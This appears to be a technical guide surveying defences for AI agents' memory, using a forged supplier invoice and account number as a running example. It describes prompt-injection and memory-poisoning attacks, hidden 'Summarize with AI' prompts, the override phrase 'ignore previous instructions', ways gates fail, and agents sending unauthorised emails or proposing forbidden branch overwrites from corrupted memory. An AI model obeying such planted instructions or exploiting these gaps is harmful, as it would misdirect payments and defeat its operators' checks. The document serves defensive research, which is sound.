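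Adding weaker models can make a panel's errors more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three frontier judges' majority vote was more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel, so a company shouldn't choose a panel by its independence alone.

These judges rated responses instead of reading digits, so the correlations may differ for scanned invoices.

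### Counting copies as one source

Documents can share a mistake too. Requiring two sources doesn't help if the second copied the first. *Epistemic Guard*, a software library that Maxwell (2026) describes in a paper of the same name, tries to merge such copies before counting sources.

For text from the web, the library splits each passage into overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two passages share. It treats passages that are similar enough as one source, so three websites carrying the same news-agency report can't satisfy a rule that requires two sources. The number of sources a claim needs depends on how dangerous an error would be and on what the agent intends to do with the claim, from mentioning it in passing to taking an irreversible action.

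In Maxwell's tests, the method merged every set of copies when about 15% of the words had changed, 40% of the sets when about 30% had changed, and none once about 45% had changed and the clauses were rearranged. An attacker can easily have a language model rewrite a page that heavily, so the method works against ordinary republishing but offers little protection against someone who wants one lie to look like several reports.

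For the register, the gate can also use the provenance labels described earlier, which list everyone who could have written a value. If the forged invoice, a reminder and a follow-up all came from Harlow Paper's mailbox, they count as one source however different their wording. The labels won't connect the mailbox with a website the attacker runs under another name, so a website that nobody at the company has checked shouldn't count towards the total.

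*Epistemic Guard* also restricts which records can enter memory as facts. Each record needs a cryptographic signature for an approved type of origin, and the library provides no way to sign a model's own prose or untrusted text from a tool. This is close to the separation Romanchuk and Bondar recommend. But a signed record of a tool call proves only what the tool returned, so a false answer from the tool can still get a valid signature.

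### Keeping "uncertain" as a verdict

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also has a category for uncertain cases, as GAMMA does with its waiting list. The system stores lessons that an agent draws from finished tasks, such as how to find a row in a web table. A model rates each attempt on whether it completed the task, fits the evidence, ran properly and would work elsewhere. The system combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1 and labels the attempt `verified_success`, `verified_fail` or `uncertain`.

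If the score falls in or near the 0.45 to 0.65 range, or the ratings disagree, MemGuard may have the model judge the attempt twice more, once focusing on the evidence and once on the risks. A lesson becomes active only if the score reaches 0.70 and a separate confidence measure reaches 0.60. Otherwise MemGuard rejects it, keeps it as provisional, or stores it as a warning about what to avoid.

MemGuard keeps the label, score and confidence attached to the lesson and uses them to help decide whether the agent retrieves it, which of two conflicting lessons prevails and when to archive it. With MemGuard, agents using Qwen-3.5-Plus completed 58.4% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, compared with 52.0% when the system used the same kind of check once and then discarded the result. MemGuard also did better than that one-time check in the 15 other combinations of model and benchmark.

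In this case, removing the extra judgments lowered scores by 1.8 to 2.8 points on the four benchmarks with Qwen-3.5-Plus. The judgments may have helped because the model had to answer a different question for each one, as with Kumar's second reading.

The labels still contain errors. The researchers inspected 800 of them and agreed with 86% of those for one model and 83% of those for another. In a separate check, later stages of the system stopped 38 of 60 wrongly approved lessons before they became active. A wrong lesson may only add a few steps to an agent's work, so the register should keep its stricter rule for uncertain account numbers.

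### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

A support score of 0.7 doesn't mean that a claim has a 70% chance of being true. To find out what a threshold achieves, the company can take a sample of past claims, have people establish the right answers, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps errors among the accepted claims below a limit, α. A common rule adds one error as a safety margin:

```
(1 + wrong claims accepted) / (1 + claims accepted)  ≤  α
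```

For a limit of 1%, the sample must contain at least 99 accepted claims if none are wrong, or 199 if one is. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, turn rules like this into guarantees. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a typical guarantee that, with a chosen level of confidence, the average error among accepted outputs is at most α, provided the sample consists of independent draws from the same source as the new cases.

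Invoices can break that condition even without an attacker. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested thresholds on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. Only 49% of the fields were correct. Three things undermined the simple rule:

- Fields from one receipt tend to go wrong together, so the sample contained only about half as much evidence as its size suggested.
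- Fitting the confidence score and choosing the threshold on the same fields made the score look too good. The error rate came out at 12.7% against a limit of 10%, and it exceeded the limit in 95% of trials.
- When many fields had the same score, the threshold had to accept or refuse them all at once, sometimes leaving no usable setting.

Gurram fixed the second problem by using separate receipts for the two jobs, and then compared several strengths of guarantee for the same 10% limit:

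| What the guarantee promises | Fields accepted | Errors among them | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit holds on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| The limit holds with 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, with a correction for fields that fail together | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| The average error per receipt stays within the limit with 90% confidence, if receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

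The weakest guarantee failed in nearly half the trials, which is allowed because the other trials balanced them out. The method in the last row rests on the most realistic assumption, but it accepted no fields in 47.5% of trials. People checked 149 fields accepted under a version of the weakest guarantee and found only two errors (1.3%). The automatic answer key had marked some correct fields as wrong, which made the thresholds stricter than necessary.

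Even the strongest of these guarantees applies to a rate over many fields, so it can't establish that one particular account number is correct. It also depends on what counted as correct in the sample. In Gurram's data, a field is correct if it matches the receipt, so an accurate reading of a forged receipt would count as correct.

A threshold calibrated on one kind of document may not work for another. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found models underconfident on structured drug labels and overconfident on free-text radiology reports, so the company should calibrate separately for typed invoices and conversational emails.

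### A separate limit for account numbers

A single error limit for all fields can hide errors in the field that matters most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a type of field makes up a share *p* of all fields, an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/*p* within that type. If 2% of the register's new values are changed account numbers, an overall limit of 1% allows up to half of those account numbers to be wrong.

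In their tests on prompt injection, they counted a change as unwanted if untrusted text had altered a value against the user's wishes. On one benchmark, a controller with a 10% overall limit kept unwanted changes to 2.9% in total but let through every attacked field that determined where an action went, such as a recipient or an account. To remedy this, they give each type of field its own threshold and limit.

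That remedy requires enough examples of each type. With *n* examples, the lowest limit on the error rate that the method can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1). If twenty of the company's suppliers change banks in a year, a threshold based on those cases could guarantee a limit of 1/21, or about 4.8%, at best, and only for changes that resemble them. Rahman and colleagues claim a guarantee only while new data resemble the calibration data or after fresh calibration, and an attacker can send something new. The company can calibrate thresholds for due dates and message categories, which it sees by the thousand, but it should continue to confirm account numbers by telephone.

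## Keeping the source attached when memories are summarised

The telephone rule keeps an unconfirmed account number out of the register, but an agent may also store notes. Many agents use a model to summarise emails and conversations in a few sentences, then read those summaries instead of the originals in later tasks. The summaries often leave out who made a statement, so the agent can later mistake an outsider's request for the company's own.

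### From "a web page said" to "the user prefers"

Suppose the forged email asks the company to use account 59103344 for all future payments. At the end of the day the agent writes a note: "Payment preference for Harlow Paper: account 59103344." The note is a fair summary of the request, but it omits that the request came from an email. On 30 June the agent finds the note during a new task, and the number looks like something an employee decided.

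When an agent summarises its memories, it can lose track of where a claim came from. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) named this failure in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In their example, a web page suggests resuming a workflow whenever someone sets up a monitor, and the agent's memory records this as the user's own workflow. Summaries can also make a claim sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which stored notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

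Such a note contains little that a text filter would flag. Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, write the notes for 30 invented attacks. Without a defence, 93.3% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action. A filter for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" left that rate unchanged, because the notes contained no such phrases. A broader filter, which also blocked web addresses and payment terms, cut the rate to 20.0% but stopped half of the legitimate actions. The broader filter stopped none of the attacks in a second set with more indirect wording.

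They also adapted 96 attacks from AgentDojo and had six models write the notes. Depending on the model, 95.8–100% of the notes presented outside content as the user's history or an established workflow, yet only 5–49% of the attacks succeeded. Memory can therefore be full of wrongly attributed claims even when the attack success rate is low. The prompt did not ask the models to track sources, so a more careful one might lower the share of misattributed notes.

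Some people plant memories on purpose. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one opens an assistant with a pre-filled prompt that tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. In Microsoft's illustration, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post, and weeks later the assistant recommends the supplier named in the prompt. Researchers have demonstrated several other routes. According to Lin and colleagues, a 2025 attack stored malicious records using only ordinary queries to the agent, and a 2026 attack needed only a web page that the agent visited during its normal work.

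### A claim has no more authority than its least trusted source

Xu and colleagues propose a program called the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. For each claim in a note, it applies this rule:

```
authority(claim) ≤ min { authority(source) : source supports the claim }
```

Higher authority means more trust, the reverse of the order in FIDES. The only exception is a recorded event, such as a user's confirmation, that covers the same user, target, type of action and scope. The model that writes the note cannot create such an event, and the firewall ignores the words "user-confirmed" if the model writes them in the text.

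The firewall has six trust levels, listed here from lowest to highest:

| Trust level | Example for the supplier agent |
|---|---|
| Unknown | A note whose source record is missing |
| External | Harlow Paper's email |
| Trusted tool | The company's balance, from the bank's system |
| User history | An employee's request from last month |
| User confirmed | An account number that an employee approved on a confirmation screen |
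| System | The company's own payment limits |

Reading outside data through a trusted tool does not make the data trusted. A message from Harlow Paper is still external when the company's email program returns it.

Every tool call also has a risk class, which sets the lowest trust level that can authorise it:

| Risk class | Examples | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search, inspect a page | External |
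| Navigate | Open a saved workflow | User history |
| Effect | Send an email, delete a file | User confirmed |
| Purchase | Make a payment or booking | User confirmed |
| Credential | Change a password | User confirmed |

Suppose the agent condenses a month of correspondence into one note: "Use the saved payments page for Harlow Paper. Send payment notices to its ledger address. Its account number is 59103344." The three claims have different sources:

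| Claim | Source | Authority | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which payments page to use | An employee's request in May | User history | Open the page |
| Where to send payment notices | Harlow Paper's email, then an employee's recorded confirmation of the address for this purpose | External, raised to user confirmed | Send the notice |
| The account number | The forged email | External | Quote the number, but not pay into it |

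Giving the whole note one label would cause problems whichever label was used. If the label were "external", the agent could not open the payments page. If it were "user confirmed", the employee's approval of an email address would also authorise a payment to the attacker.

Software finds the relevant claim by matching the account number, address or file in the tool call against the stored records. If several records match, it uses the least trusted one unless a confirmation covers that exact target. When a model instead had to infer the source from the note's wording, a strict version of the check blocked every legitimate action and a permissive version let through 98.4% of the attacks.

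No unauthorised high-risk action passed the complete firewall in any of the main tests. This was almost certain from the start, because the legitimate actions had a recorded confirmation and the attacks did not. The result confirms that the program applies its rule, but it depends on the records being correct. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded. When they relabelled 10% of the risky actions as mere reading, 11.2% of the attacks succeeded. When they removed 20% of the source records, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%.

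A forger can also defeat the firewall by persuading an employee to press "confirm", because the confirmation is then genuine. For bank details, the recorded event should therefore be the telephone call.

### Recording which memories a note came from

An agent may summarise its summaries. It summarises the forged email in a note for June, then summarises that note in one for the quarter, and by autumn it may no longer retrieve the email itself. A digital signature on the quarterly note proves that the agent wrote it, but not what the agent had read.

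*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that signs every memory and records its parents, the earlier memories that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each link to a parent has a weight from 0 to 1 for how strongly that parent influenced the new memory. The new memory takes the trust label of the least trusted parent whose link weight is above a threshold. Before the agent takes a sensitive action, software checks the labels of the memories that led to it.

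In one test, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and read only the summary in the next. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and the agent sent an unauthorised email. MemLineage kept the link to the document and blocked the email. When Ouyang and Hou repeated the test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent sent the email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

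MemLineage can also set rules for individual arguments. In six AgentDojo banking tasks, a trusted bill, but not a to-do item from outside, could determine who received a payment. Ouyang and Hou made the agent deliberately vulnerable by having it treat workflow records in tool results as instructions. The attacks then succeeded in all six cases without MemLineage and in none with it. One version replaced the attacker's recipient with the one on the bill. With this version, the agent completed four of the six tasks, compared with two when the gate only blocked the action. However, the researchers took the trusted bill's details from the benchmark's answers, whereas a company would need a reliable source for them.

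The weak point is the weights, which a second model can estimate but may set too low. If it scores the forged email at 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3, the link doesn't count. If no parent is above the threshold, MemLineage by default labels the new memory trusted. Long chains of summaries make this more likely. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose scores started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each summary. By the fifth summary the weight was 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so the untrusted label disappeared.

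A company can avoid the estimates by giving every retrieved memory full weight, but that brings back label creep. A stricter setting blocks any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parents. This stops attacks that hide the link, but it also keeps the agent from acting on an employee's own stored reminder to send an email, unless the employee approves it again.

### Confirming the exact value

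In *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model, which plans and calls tools, never reads untrusted memory, so the system does not need to estimate influence. It trusts only what the user typed and the exact values that someone has confirmed. A quarantined model searches everything else, and the privileged model receives an opaque reference, or handle, that looks the same whether the search found a genuine email, a forged one or nothing.

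Suppose Harlow Paper's forged email is in memory on 30 June:

1. An employee types "Pay Harlow Paper 18400".
2. The privileged model asks for the account number. The quarantined model finds 59103344, and the privileged model receives only a handle.
3. The privileged model calls the payment tool with the amount and the handle. The amount passes because it matches what the employee typed, but the handle triggers a confirmation.
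4. The gate shows 59103344, its source and the employee's request.
5. If the employee rejects the number, no payment takes place. If they accept it, the gate stores a new, confirmed copy for use with the payment tool, and the original stays untrusted.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement and check the proofs in Lean for a single user. Action integrity means that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user confirmed for that tool, whatever an attacker has planted.

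Reasoning integrity concerns the model's decisions. Suppose two runs have the same typed requests and random choices but different emails in memory. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the privileged model behaves identically. Hidden text can therefore affect the model only through something the gate displayed.

Both theorems hold even if the employee approves the forged number. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in PerMIT means "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". The gate is also weaker than the blind telephone check under robust endorsement, because it shows the candidate value to the person judging it.

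An approval covers a value and a tool, but not the purpose, the date or the other arguments. Once an employee has approved account number 40718265 for the payment tool, the agent could send another supplier's money to that account without asking again. A payment system would need its own rule that ties the number to Harlow Paper.

### What the Trojan Hippo test measured

Trojan Hippo is a 2026 benchmark for attacks stored in an agent's memory. The agent reads an email containing a hidden instruction and saves the instruction to memory. Some sessions later, the user brings up a sensitive subject such as tax or health, which triggers the instruction to send the user's message to the attacker.

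Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4. In one undefended set-up that searched stored passages, attacks succeeded 0% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. None succeeded against PerMIT when the agent's own model or one of two small Qwen models made the confirmation decisions.

The gate's decisions may have added little protection. A gate that accepted every request let through no attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and 10% with the other two models. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from hiding the content or from the quarantined model returning a harmless value. The test gives little evidence that a model at the gate would recognise a false account number.

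Models checking their own requests also rejected 9–14% of harmless values, and the small Qwen models rejected 8–32%. At those rates, a company would still need employees to review the rejections.

One rival defence was supposed to block outgoing email once the agent had read anything untrusted, but with GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks got through in each of two memory set-ups. Jiang and colleagues traced the failures to a bug in the code. The email search marked the session as untrusted in one record, but the sending tool checked a different one.

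### Memory that gains trust from many confirmations

PerMIT can also pool confirmations. In the tested version, a shared entry that ten users or agents had confirmed for a tool became available to everyone without another check. Each identity could endorse an entry only once. A rejection froze the entry's promotion and sent it to a panel of up to 31 later users. Twenty acceptances cleared the entry, and 12 rejections removed it.

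Jiang and colleagues calculate that a poisoned entry has at most a 0.9% chance of promotion per attempt, if the attacker controls two identities and honest reviewers catch it at least 60% of the time. The limit has two parts:

```
eight honest reviewers all miss it:   0.4^8  ≈  0.07%
the panel wrongly clears it:                 ≈  0.83%
```

Asking for more than ten confirmations would therefore barely lower the limit. Better reviewers would help more, and so would reviewers who don't share blind spots.

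In a live test, communities of up to 90 agents built shared notes on telecoms support, and none of 12 planted injections reached the trusted tier. A single model family did all the reviewing in each run, so the result doesn't show how a mixed community would do. However, in the largest communities, agents given the unfiltered notes scored higher on average than those given the promoted notes, for all three models tested.

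### Gating at writing, reading or acting

A gate can check a claim when the agent writes it to memory, when a later task reads it, or when the agent is about to act on it. Each point offers different information:

| When the gate checks | What it can use | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The original text and its source | Foresee how a later task will use the claim |
| Reading | The current question | Recover a source that the note has lost |
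| Acting | The exact value, the tool and the risk | Check an answer that leads to no tool call |

Tests of the firewall show why a check at the moment of action depends on what the agent recorded earlier. With notes written by the small model Qwen2.5-3B, 96.7% of attacks succeeded when the text mentioned the source but nothing was checked before the action. Checking before the action without a reliable record of sources stopped every attack, but also every legitimate action. Only combining the check with a reliable record distinguished attacks from legitimate actions.

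The question is first available to a gate when memories are read, so a gate at this point can hold back an accurate note that would mislead the assistant. *What to Admit and How to Present* tested two such gates on the memories in *MemSyco-Bench*. The first judged whole notes and reduced failures from 46.2% to 39.5%. The second split notes into parts and reduced failures to 37.4%. Both also withheld useful memories. The share of cases where the assistant ignored a preference it should have used rose from 14.7% to 22.3% with the first gate and 20.0% with the second. A gate that selected memories by their relevance to the question had no clear overall effect, probably because a misleading memory is usually on topic.

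Even when headings explained what each admitted memory was for, the model followed a stored claim over contradictory evidence in front of it 82–85% of the time. With no memories, it was never misled this way. The words "unverified, from an email" are therefore weak protection if a note containing 59103344 reaches the model that chooses where to send money.

The agent can also look up the source when it reads a memory. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built WikiTrace, which links each stored lesson to a summary of the task it came from and to the full log. The agent follows the links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed task. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent with links scored 90.2 on average, compared with 87.0 for one with the same lessons but no links and 79.5 for one with no memory.

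The links also prevented some of the harm memory can do. Of the tasks the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with both the lessons and the links. It failed 9.7% when rerun without memory, so both rates are within the ordinary variation between runs. In a separate comparison, wrong or misapplied lessons caused half as many failures with the links as without them.

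WikiTrace helps with accidental errors but not forged sources, since rereading a forged email would only confirm the number it contains. Opening the original also brings any planted instructions back into the model's context, so an agent that handles outside email should have a quarantined model open it instead.

A check before each payment doesn't stop an employee from passing on an untrusted account number. The firewall lets the agent quote external memories, so an employee who asks for Harlow Paper's account number may get 59103344. If they type it into their next request, PerMIT will treat it as trusted because a user typed it. The agent should therefore answer such questions from the register, and when it quotes any other source, software should display the source and status beside the number.

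## Withdrawing a claim accepted by mistake

In July, Harlow Paper's bookkeeper rings to ask why the company hasn't paid the £18,400 invoice. The agent sent the money on 30 June to account 59103344, which the register lists as Harlow's. The gate accepted that account number on 9 June, after an employee recorded a call confirming it. But the employee had dialled the phone number printed on the forged invoice, and nobody had programmed the gate to compare that phone number with the one on file.

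Any gate will eventually accept something false. A calibrated threshold tolerates a stated share of errors, and a telephone check depends on the person who makes the call. The company therefore needs a way to withdraw a claim along with whatever relied on it, which is possible only if the gate saves the necessary information from the start:

| What the gate stores | Entry for 59103344 | Use in a withdrawal |
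|---|---|---|
| Source | The email of 3 June and its scan | Finds other claims from the same email |
| Rule and evidence | The telephone rule, the caller, the time and the number dialled | Finds other claims accepted through the same fault |
| Previous value | The old account number and the reason for trusting it | Gives the employee a number to check |
| Later uses | The payee saved at the bank and the payment of 30 June | Shows which records to withdraw and which actions to follow up |

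The company can now search for every account number that an employee confirmed by calling a phone number not on file. Without the entry for the rule, it would have to repeat every call.

### Beliefs that keep their reasons

Artificial intelligence researchers worked out how to withdraw beliefs long before language models. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that records a justification for each belief another program derives. According to the summary in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986), a simple justification has two lists of beliefs, and it is valid when every belief on the first list holds and none on the second does. The system withdraws a belief once none of its justifications is valid.

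The second list allows for exceptions. The register could contain this justification:

```
the old account number is active
    if:      the signed contract gives it
    unless:  the gate has accepted a newer number
```

Accepting 59103344 made the old number inactive. Withdrawing 59103344 makes the old number active again, because the contract still supports it.

Doyle's system also rules out circular support. Suppose the agent copied 59103344 from the register into a contact note, and the gate later counted the note as evidence for the register. Each record would then support the other even after the company rejected the email. The system prevents this by requiring every chain of reasons to start outside such a circle.

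De Kleer's version labels each belief with the alternative sets of assumptions from which it follows. The belief holds if every assumption in at least one set holds, so the system can check it by comparing sets instead of going through all the justifications again.

Suppose the attacker had copied a genuine invoice and changed only the bank details. The company's records rest on four assumptions:

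- **E**: Harlow Paper wrote the email of 3 June.
- **C**: The call of 9 June reached Harlow Paper.
- **D**: The purchase order and the warehouse's delivery note are accurate.
- **B**: The bank statement is accurate.

By July the company knows that E and C are false:

| Record | Sets that support it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow Paper's account is 59103344 | {E, C} | Withdrawn |
| The saved payee for Harlow Paper uses 59103344 | {E, C} | Withdrawn |
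| June's paper cost £18,400 | {E} or {D} | Stands, because of D |
| The company sent £18,400 to 59103344 | {B} | Stands |
| The company has settled June's invoice | {E, C, B} | Withdrawn |

The price of June's paper stays on record because the order and the delivery note support it without the email. If the company had deleted every claim in the email, it would also have lost its record of what it owes Harlow Paper.

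Both systems rely on the other program to report what each inference used. Ordinary code that copies an account number into a list of payees can report exactly what it used, but a language model can't.

### When a model made the derivation

Software can log everything a model read before it wrote a note. *MemShift* (2026) points out that such a log only approximates what the note depends on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what influenced a result from what supports it, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. The gate should therefore store both the model's context and the evidence the model cited.

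Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested how reliable those citations are. Claude Sonnet built a graph of linked facts from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers since retracted. For each item, the model had to supply a receipt listing alternative sets of source statements, as de Kleer's labels do. Choudhary then removed the retracted papers and asked the model five times whether it would still reach each affected conclusion. Another test removed every statement that used a particular type of relation.

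When the model had judged that two names meant the same thing, its receipts matched the retest 68% of the time for retracted papers and 85% for relations. For summaries, the figures were 33% and 36%, and every wrong receipt marked the summary as one that could stay. The format caused much of the problem. Each summary had several sentences but only one list of evidence, so the whole summary could stay if the evidence supported just one sentence. With a receipt for each sentence, agreement rose to 100% and 88%.

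These percentages come from groups of only 7 to 29 items, or up to 124 when Choudhary counted sentences separately. Summary receipts were also less reliable in ten further tests with randomly chosen papers, where 41% wrongly kept a summary. The retest can also fail because a model may repeat a conclusion it knows from training even if no remaining source supports it.

The company might instead delete the forged email and have the model rewrite all its notes. Choudhary found that two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248. Comparing the old notes with the new ones would therefore mostly show the model's ordinary variation rather than the effect of the email.

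If nobody recorded the links between claims, a model can look for them later. *TRACE* (2026) scans broadly for earlier statements that new evidence might invalidate, then checks each statement and the new evidence against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel itinerary, but a conversation about trains does not. Both steps rely on a model's judgment and can miss a link.

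### Withdrawing every descendant or only the likely ones

If the company isn't sure which records depended on the email, it can withdraw everything the email might have affected, or only the records that probably depended on it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, compared similar policies for an agent that publishes software and other linked objects. In one simulated history, a library passes a safety check that depends on a signing key. Much later, a user says that someone has revoked the key, but doesn't mention the library. An agent with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the objects that failed because of something they depended on.

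Their system, Tether, records which versions each passed check relied on. When the agent next reads its memory, Tether withdraws any pass whose support has failed. The alternative withdraws every earlier pass after any failure:

| How the agent learned the links | Withdraw only recorded dependents | Withdraw every earlier pass |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the check | 0.3% published wrongly, 0.63 checks per object | 0.3% published wrongly, 0.83 checks per object |
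| Sometimes in a different session | 9.1% published wrongly, 0.60 checks per object | None published wrongly, 0.85 checks per object |

The percentages cover objects with a failure somewhere in what they depend on. In the second row, the agent wrongly published 1 of 370 such objects when Tether had the full chain of links, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should check everything if even one mistake is unacceptable.

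Broad withdrawal wastes effort on sound records. In the first row's test, the agent rechecked nearly every unaffected object after a broad withdrawal and about one in seven under Tether. Deleting records instead of rechecking them loses information. In Choudhary's graph, deleting everything linked to a withdrawn source kept invalid items out of all the test searches but lost up to 1.6 percentage points of the valid results. Following the receipts left invalid items in 0.8% of searches after the retractions and 2.1% after the removal of a relation. Deleting only the facts that came directly from the withdrawn sources left invalid items in 28.0% and 36.8% of searches, respectively.

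The company can choose a different method for each field in the register. It should suspend every account number that the forged email or the faulty call might have affected, because few suppliers change banks and each needs only one new call. Code can easily recalculate due dates from the contracts. For notes that cannot lead to a payment, following the recorded links is probably enough.

Suspending a record is also safer than deleting it or marking it false, since a claim that has lost its support may still be true. Tether shows a withdrawn pass as unsettled and recomputes its status each time the record is read. When Wang and colleagues stored the withdrawn status instead, the agent wrongly published 2.0% of the affected objects, up from 0.3%, because the model that updated the memory left more failed objects marked as passing.

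Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep replaced values as history and mark records that depend on them as needing verification. This lets an agent say which account the company used in June without paying into it again. When the researchers stopped marking dependent records, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be chance. They had also supplied the dependency links between records themselves.

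### StateWise replaces the wrong record

Withdrawing 59103344 prevents another payment to the thief, but the agent still needs an account number to pay Harlow Paper. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, measured the effect of such a gap on 150 coding tasks. In 125 of them the agent had to carry out an operation, and in the other 25 it had to recognise that it should stop. They ran GPT-5.6-sol with one important memory record correct, corrupted or removed, and kept everything else the same. They then gave the agent with the corrupted record their repair system, StateWise:

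| Memory | Correct and safe outcomes, all tasks | Operations completed correctly and safely | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted record | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

Removing the bad record prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent still completed less than half as many operations as with the correct record. Replacing the bad record with the correct one therefore matters as much as removing it. This fits the earlier finding in *MemDoctor* that restoring the original fact corrected most wrong answers.

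One corrupted record stated that a branch, a separate line of work on a program's code, was unprotected. The agent therefore proposed overwriting the branch's history, which the project's rules prohibited. StateWise handles such a case in five steps:

1. It intercepts the proposed action before it has any outside effect.
2. It removes or changes one relevant record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, that record influenced it.
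3. It checks the record's source, age and scope. If these don't settle the matter, it inspects the workspace without changing anything, or asks the developer about choices only the developer can make. It then classes the record as valid, defective or unresolved.
4. It replaces a defective value, but only for the projects or branches the new evidence covers. It keeps the old value and the evidence as history.
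5. The agent plans again, and a separate check compares the new action with the corrected records, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If an important record is still unresolved, the agent stops.

StateWise found that the branch was protected and corrected the record. The agent then opened a pull request, which asks other developers to review the change.

The agent completed none of the 125 operations when either checking the record or saving the correction was left out. Asking a person to approve each action prevented unsafe ones, but the agent completed only 23.2% of the operations, or 29.6% when it also explained its reasons. On another set of 150 tasks, the agent reached correct and safe outcomes in 42.0% when told to refresh its information, compared with 88.7% with StateWise.

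The corrections also carried over to later tasks. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing everything except the stored memory between tasks. After a chance to repair the record in the first task, StateWise succeeded in 92.7% of the later tasks, about the same as an agent whose memory was correct from the start (91.7%). An agent with no memory completed none. MemLineage, which tracks where memories came from, succeeded in 1.0%, because a record from a trusted source can still be out of date.

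StateWise did better than the agent with correct memory on the main test, so some of its success must come from the extra checks and planning, not only from repairing the record. Each test task had only one faulty record, and the developers were simulated. With three other planning models and GPT-5.6-sol, the rate of correct and safe outcomes ranged from 80.0% to 94.4% on a separate set of only 20 cases.

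The supplier agent can't inspect Harlow Paper's bank account the way StateWise inspects a workspace. An employee has to call Harlow Paper on the telephone number already on file, even though its bookkeeper has just called. Otherwise an attacker could report a correct account number as fraudulent and offer a replacement. A single complaint is enough to suspend payments, but the replacement account number must pass the full test. So must the old account number that became active again, because Harlow Paper may have closed that account since June.

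### Payments already made

Changing the register will not bring back the £18,400. The record of the payment must stay, because it is true and the bank and the police will need it. The only entry to withdraw is the conclusion that the company has settled June's invoice. The company still owes Harlow Paper the money and may end up paying twice.

Employees can use the list of later uses to decide what to do next. They should first cancel any scheduled payments to 59103344, which can still be stopped, and then ask the bank to try to recover the completed one. If the agent sent the number to the accounts team, someone must also send a correction, because withdrawing the record doesn't change the copy the team already has. The gate should also add 59103344 to its list of rejected numbers.

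Withdrawal could have prevented the loss only between 9 June, when the gate accepted the account number, and 30 June, when the agent paid. The company can give suppliers a chance to object before payment by writing to their postal address on file whenever it accepts a new account number. Harlow Paper would then have had up to three weeks to object.

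## Testing a gate and reading the results

The company should run the gate on a copy of the register with a dummy payment tool before the gate handles real money. Before seeing any scores, the company should also decide which results would stop deployment.

| Round | What to run | What to measure | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | Past emails with known answers | Share of true claims accepted; tasks completed | Employees can't clear the held claims in time, or an account number enters the register without a recorded call |
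| Honest errors | The same emails with misread digits, swapped digits and missed changes | Contamination rate for each field | A wrong account number enters the register, or another field exceeds its limit |
| False values | Forged emails that contain no instructions | Attack success rate | One attack changes an account number or causes a payment |
| Informed attackers | People and models that know the rules and can revise their attacks | Successes, and the attempts each one took | Any attack works; after a repair, the round starts again with new attacks |
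| Checks removed | The error and attack rounds again, with each check off in turn and then all of them off | Change in errors, successful attacks and costs | The attacks fail even with every check off, because then the tests say nothing about the gate |

The clean runs need to include rare events as well as routine ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that a strict list of approved payees blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which cut the share of clean tasks completed from 100% to 80%. If the company's sample contained no genuine changes of bank, the telephone rule would appear to have no drawbacks.

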